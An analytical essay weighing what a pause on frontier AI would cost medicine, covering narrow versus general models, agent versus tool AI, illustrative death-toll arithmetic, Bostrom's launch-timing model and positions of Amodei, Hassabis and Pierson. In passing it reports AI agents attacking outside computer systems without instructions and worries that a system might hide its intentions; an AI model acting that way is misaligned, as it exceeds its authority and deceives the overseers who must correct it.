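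This supports Aguirre's view that people have barely begun to use the general models they already have. But permission to use a model doesn't guarantee access to it. Hospitals that rent a model depend on its owner to keep it running, and the owner may retire it for commercial reasons. A ban on training would also come too late to stop OpenAI's internal model, but protein designers would benefit from it only if OpenAI released it and the law allowed the release.

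Specialised models can also depend on general ones for their training. OpenAI built GPT-4b micro, a protein-engineering model, from a scaled-down version of GPT-4o. OpenAI reports in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* that larger versions trained on more data did predictably better. During a pause, developers could still start from existing general models, subject to any limit on post-training such as MIRI's, but their starting point would stop improving.

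Some products are hard to classify as either narrow or frontier AI. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* calls the model both "our specialized model for life sciences research" and "our frontier reasoning model". A pause would probably spare its successor if regulators classified models by purpose, but might not if they went by general ability.

Academic researchers are also combining narrow and general models. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) attached a protein-folding component to Qwen, a general language model, so that it can reply in text or predict a protein's structure. Training it on proteins lowered its score on 350 general exam questions from 77.4% to 70.3%, so it lost some general ability but did not become a narrow model.

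### Bounded services or agents

If AI keeps getting more useful as it gets more general, it matters whether general AI has to be an agent. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that it does not.

Drexler started from AI development, which consists of many separate tasks, such as designing models, preparing data and running tests. Developers can automate each task with a system that has a limited job and limited resources. Together, these systems could produce a new service for almost any task people ask for. The collection would then be as general as anyone could want, although no single system in it would pursue long-term goals of its own. Drexler argued that people could get the benefits without building dangerous agents, though he didn't deny that they could build them.

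A medical version of Drexler's approach might have one service propose molecules, another predict side effects and a third plan a trial, with researchers choosing the aims. But his approach relies on automating AI research, one of the things pause advocates most want to prevent. A treaty as strict as MIRI's would probably block it, even if each medical service were harmless.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that a world with only tool AIs wouldn't last. Agents are more useful because people want results, not advice on how to get them. Agents are also faster because they don't have to wait for human approval. If a person accounts for half the time a process takes, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed.

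Branwen's other reason is that agents learn better. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next will learn more than one that takes whatever it is given. He compares this to a clinical trial that researchers can stop as soon as the answer is clear, which may need far fewer patients than a trial of fixed size. He adds that an agent can always decline to act, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool.

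Anthropic's project supports his first reason. Claude did work that would take an expert days, and made choices that a specialist would normally make. For one target, RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an open competition. The comparison isn't a fair one, because nobody gave human experts the same tools, budget and deadline. The project is much weaker evidence about learning, because Claude used narrow models that other people had already trained.

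The agent did not make the tools redundant either. Cai and colleagues point out that an agent built from existing software can't accurately predict the structure of an uncharacterised protein without AlphaFold or a related model. They also report that current agents remain "brittle on realistic analysis tasks". For now, the narrow models look like the services Drexler described, with an agent of the kind Branwen described choosing among them.

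Branwen's point about slow human steps is weaker in medicine than in fields such as share trading. Claude's projects took 24 to 48 hours, but developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years. If a scientist spent five extra days checking the agent's choices, that would add less than 0.2% to a 10-year project. Keeping people in charge does take expert labour, though, and a laboratory without an expert may have nobody to do the checking.

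Whether Claude's project counts as Tool AI is debatable. People chose the targets, set the budget and ordered the tests, but Claude made every design decision between those steps. Aguirre doesn't want people to delegate "key important decisions", and nobody supplied the numerical guarantee he wants for autonomous systems. Both problems look fixable for protein design. A scientist could approve the binding site and the final list, which would make much of the system a tool again.

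### Demis Hassabis on AlphaFold and general AI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. In his Nobel lecture, he said this approach suits scientific problems with a huge number of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data or a good simulator. Protein folding meets these criteria, but deciding how to treat an elderly patient with five illnesses does not, or at least not yet, because doctors have no single score to optimise and the data are messy.

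Hassabis always aimed beyond AlphaFold. DeepMind's founding mission was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, and he still sees general AI as the ultimate tool for science. Aguirre disagrees, and would block general AI until someone can show that it is safe, while letting researchers continue with lesser tools.

They are closer on timing. Hassabis told The Guardian in August 2025 that he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer while researchers did more work like AlphaFold and perhaps cured cancer. At Davos in January 2026, he said that a somewhat slower pace would be better for society, and that he would probably support a pause if every other company and country joined in. Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" in December 2026 that he had also backed the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for that September. A slowdown would still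 let companies train more capable general models, but later.

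## What a pause would cost medicine

If some useful medical AI depends on frontier models, a pause would delay some treatments, and some of the people waiting for them would die. Many opponents of a pause consider this the main moral argument against it. The argument's strength depends on how many people would die and how much safer the delay would make everyone else.

### The argument that delay kills

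The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, described AI as a universal problem solver that could fix scores of common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder".

Fortune (2023) asked, "Is anyone seriously calling for a deceleration of AI in science and medicine?" Hardly anyone is, but a pause on frontier AI would slow medical work that relies on general models, even if it exempted narrow AI.

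Andreessen calls blocking a life-saving technology murder, but he leaves out the lives that AI might end, which Fortune also asked about. By the same reasoning, releasing a lethal technology must be murder too. His accusation therefore can't show that a pause is wrong without a comparison of the lives AI might save and the lives it might end.

### An illustrative sum

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, using made-up percentages, that AI-driven medicine could prevent 10% of those deaths and that half of this benefit depends on new frontier models. A pause that delays that half by one year would then lead to 60 million × 10% × 50% = 3 million more deaths.

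The 3 million deaths from a one-year pause would be about 0.04% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, so the pause would break even, in expected lives, if it cut the probability of human extinction by about 0.04 percentage points. A twenty-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths and would have to cut that probability by about 0.7 points to break even.

The "half" in this sum depends on the exemption for narrow AI. If exempt tools could deliver nine-tenths of the benefit, only a tenth would be lost, but all of it would be lost if the exemption failed and the pause stopped all AI-driven medicine.

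| Share of the medical benefit that the pause delays | Lives lost in a one-year delay | Cut in extinction risk needed | Lives lost in a twenty-year delay | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 million | 0.007 points | 12 million | 0.15 points |
| 50% | 3 million | 0.04 points | 60 million | 0.7 points |
| 100% | 6 million | 0.07 points | 120 million | 1.5 points |

Someone who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 10% will find all of these cuts in risk small. For someone who puts it at 0.1%, a one-year pause in the middle row would have to remove more than a third of the risk to break even, and even removing all of it would not be enough for a twenty-year pause.

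This calculation gives every death equal weight, although most people who die are old. If each prevented death added ten years of life, and the average person alive today has 40 years left, the cut in extinction risk needed to justify a one-year pause would fall from 0.04 percentage points to about 0.01. Counting the people who would never be born after an extinction would lower it further.

Other omissions make the harm from a pause look too small. The calculation leaves out illness that doesn't kill and every benefit of AI outside medicine. It also caps the medical benefit at a tenth of deaths, which AI's more enthusiastic supporters would think absurdly low.

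### Pauses that last too long or backfire

In the EA Forum's 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett warned that a temporary pause could become indefinite. He saw a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. He cited Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima disaster. The government planned for the moratorium to last three months, but it became part of a complete phase-out.

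Barnett noted that biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. He thought an AI pause would be harder to end, because he knew of no way to prove that a new system is safe if it might hide its intentions.

The risk of a pause lasting longer than planned raises the expected number of deaths, even for a short pause. In the illustrative calculation, a one-year pause with a 10% chance of lasting twenty years has an expected length of 2.9 years. It would lead to 8.7 million deaths on average, nearly three times as many as a one-year pause that was certain to end on time.

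Nora Belrose argued in the same debate that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. She said that safety researchers would have only older models to test their ideas on, that capabilities might jump when the pause ended, and that some research would move underground or to countries with looser rules. If she is right, a pause of any length fails the test, because lives would be lost without any reduction in extinction risk.

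### Nick Bostrom's model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his earlier work on the dangers of superintelligence, has since modeled the harm of delaying it mathematically in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and points out that 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

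Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. He supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years if *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

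This compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make it safer. In his basic timing model the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, and people keep dying at the present rate. The best launch date is the point at which further waiting would lose as much to ordinary deaths as it gained in safety:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

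Here *t* is the wait in years, *p* is the risk of extinction if launch happens today, and *r* is the rate at which that risk declines. The yearly death rates before and after superintelligence are *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400.

If the starting risk is 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, the formula gives a wait of 9.4 years before launch. If safety work halves the risk each year, the wait is 3.9 years. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, the formula gives no wait, because waiting would barely lower the risk while people go on dying. Bostrom finds that most of the best delays are under ten years.

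These waits don't make the launch safe by ordinary standards. After 9.4 years in the first case, superintelligence would still have a 19% chance of killing everyone. Launching at that risk is still worthwhile in Bostrom's model because a survivor would gain more than a thousand years of life. He counts only people alive today and leaves future generations for other work.

Bostrom has been fairly open about the limits of his analysis. In a forum post introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and he writes in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still finds the paper's support for accelerating AI "abhorrent". Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, is one of the people alive today whose interests Bostrom set out to protect.

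An exemption for medicine could change Bostrom's result considerably. He says that effective anti-ageing treatments, perhaps from specialised AI, would make it reasonable to wait much longer for superintelligence. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

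But Bostrom doubts that AI systems short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. He summarizes the best strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment, when they can study the actual system, whereas a frontier pause would stop them much earlier.

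### Trials, queues and unused treatments

Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, disputes a promise behind the delay argument. She told the Center for Humane Technology in an interview that superintelligence would not cure cancer in the way its promoters describe. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter, so she is hardly neutral, but her objections concern medicine more than AI.

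*AI vs Cancer summary*, a digest of her case, blames the quality of the data and the length of experiments. Hospitals designed their electronic records for billing, and up to 70% of biomedical findings fail to replicate, so an AI trained on them learns many errors. Experiments are slow because a chronic disease can take decades to run its course. COVID takes about two weeks, so its vaccine, which took nine months and which people often cite as proof that medicine can move fast, is a poor guide to how long work on chronic disease will take.

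The journalist Kelsey Piper expects AI to transform a great deal, but she has similar doubts about cancer. *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026) reports her view that language models do best at tasks whose answers someone can check, and that cancer research is full of tasks whose answers nobody can check. Demsas is cautiously optimistic, because AI is good at finding patterns and could catch more cancers early. Nearly all patients with localised breast cancer survive five years, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread.

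Slow trials weaken the delay argument less than these critics suggest. If every new drug needs ten years of testing and a pause delays a drug's discovery by one year, patients get it after eleven years instead of ten. The long trials postpone the deaths caused by the pause but don't reduce their number.

If laboratories already have more promising drugs than hospitals can test, new ones have to wait for a place in a trial, and delaying their discovery does little harm. The critics' case would therefore be much stronger if they could show that good candidates are waiting for places, but long trials alone aren't evidence of that.

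A similar queue may already exist in diagnosis. The physician Sumant Ranji uses AI in his practice, but warns that it may send more patients for scans than the health system can handle. Doctors would think they were diagnosing patients faster when the patients were "just queuing for longer", and one patient's faster diagnosis could delay everyone else's.

Many people also go without effective care that already exists. Demsas's sources report that about 25% of American adults were behind on recommended screening for breast, cervical or colorectal cancer in 2021. Antiviral drugs cure 95% of the hepatitis C patients who take them, yet two-thirds of patients don't get proper treatment. If new AI-designed drugs also reached only a third of the people who needed them, the 3 million lives in the illustrative calculation would fall to 1 million.

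A pause would leave existing models in use, and they can help with some of these obstacles. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, has used Claude to build a platform that reduces the paperwork for clinical trials.

### Dario Amodei on slowing down without stopping

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued both for and against moving quickly on AI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He also argued that clinical trials take long largely because most new drugs barely work, and that a drug with a big effect would be shown to work sooner.

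By September 2026, Amodei wanted AI companies to slow down, though he still predicted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father had died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. But he had become alarmed that AI was speeding up its own development, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that summer without instructions. He argued that slowing capability gains by even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

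Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, Belrose's point about safety research is much weaker, since researchers would have plenty to study during a pause now.

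*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the second is about what people would lose if AI were delayed. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

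So Amodei now supports slowing frontier AI but still opposes stopping it. His company, Anthropic, sells frontier models and therefore has an obvious interest in a policy that lets training continue. Even so, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require at least 60 to 90 days.

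Pacing slows the improvement of frontier models regardless of their intended use, so unlike an exemption for narrow AI, it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is narrow. The maker of a mammogram reader could keep working under pacing or under a pause with an exemption. A clinic that relies on a general model would get its next upgrade late under pacing, while under a pause it would have to wait until the pause ended. The 14-day wait should hold medicine back even less, because it applies to AI research and a biologist could use the new model in the meantime.

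Pacing leads to deaths by the same arithmetic as a pause. In the illustrative calculation, a six-week delay to new frontier models leads to about 350,000 deaths, and the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain would lead to 3 to 6 million. Amodei accepts some delay, as he must to support pacing consistently. Some business leaders oppose even pacing. Ravi Kumar S, who runs the technology services company Cognizant, published *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (2026) in TIME two weeks after Amodei's September essay.

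Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Amodei's slowdown is much too short. He thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, and he wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If he is right about the time required, the loss to medicine is closer to the twenty-year columns of the table than to the one-year columns, and the quality of any exemption matters a great deal. MIRI's treaty could last for decades, and MIRI admits that its plan forgoes beneficial capabilities.

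### Emma Pierson's reply

Emma Pierson is an AI professor with a personal reason to want faster progress. In a June 2026 Atlantic article, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, she writes that she carries a mutation that gives women a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by age 40. She was 35, and surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier. Amodei mentored her when they both hoped to use AI to detect cancer.

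Pierson doubts that AI will cure cancer soon enough to help her. An AI can play millions of games of chess against itself, but nobody may experiment freely on cancer patients, and the data from real trials are limited. She also thinks that researchers have barely begun to use the AI they already have. AlphaFold has not yet revolutionised drug development, and her own students now analyse medical data by describing what they want in plain English.

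She would welcome more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only effect. But she thinks it is arriving too fast for society to manage its other effects, and she would accept a higher personal risk in return for more time.

Pierson's willingness to wait carries moral weight because a delay would harm her too, but it doesn't show that other patients should agree. Bostrom points out that old and sick people have the most to gain from an early launch and the least time to wait for a safer one. Pierson may have decades left to benefit from a later cure, but someone with advanced cancer probably does not.

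Pierson's best evidence against hurrying is Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 that month. The company feared that people would use the model to develop biological weapons, so it temporarily blocked most basic questions about biology, which made the model far less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. Within days, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely. Knowledge of biology makes a frontier model useful to cancer researchers, but it can also lead the developer or a government to withhold the model, so some of the medical benefit might reach patients late even without a pause.
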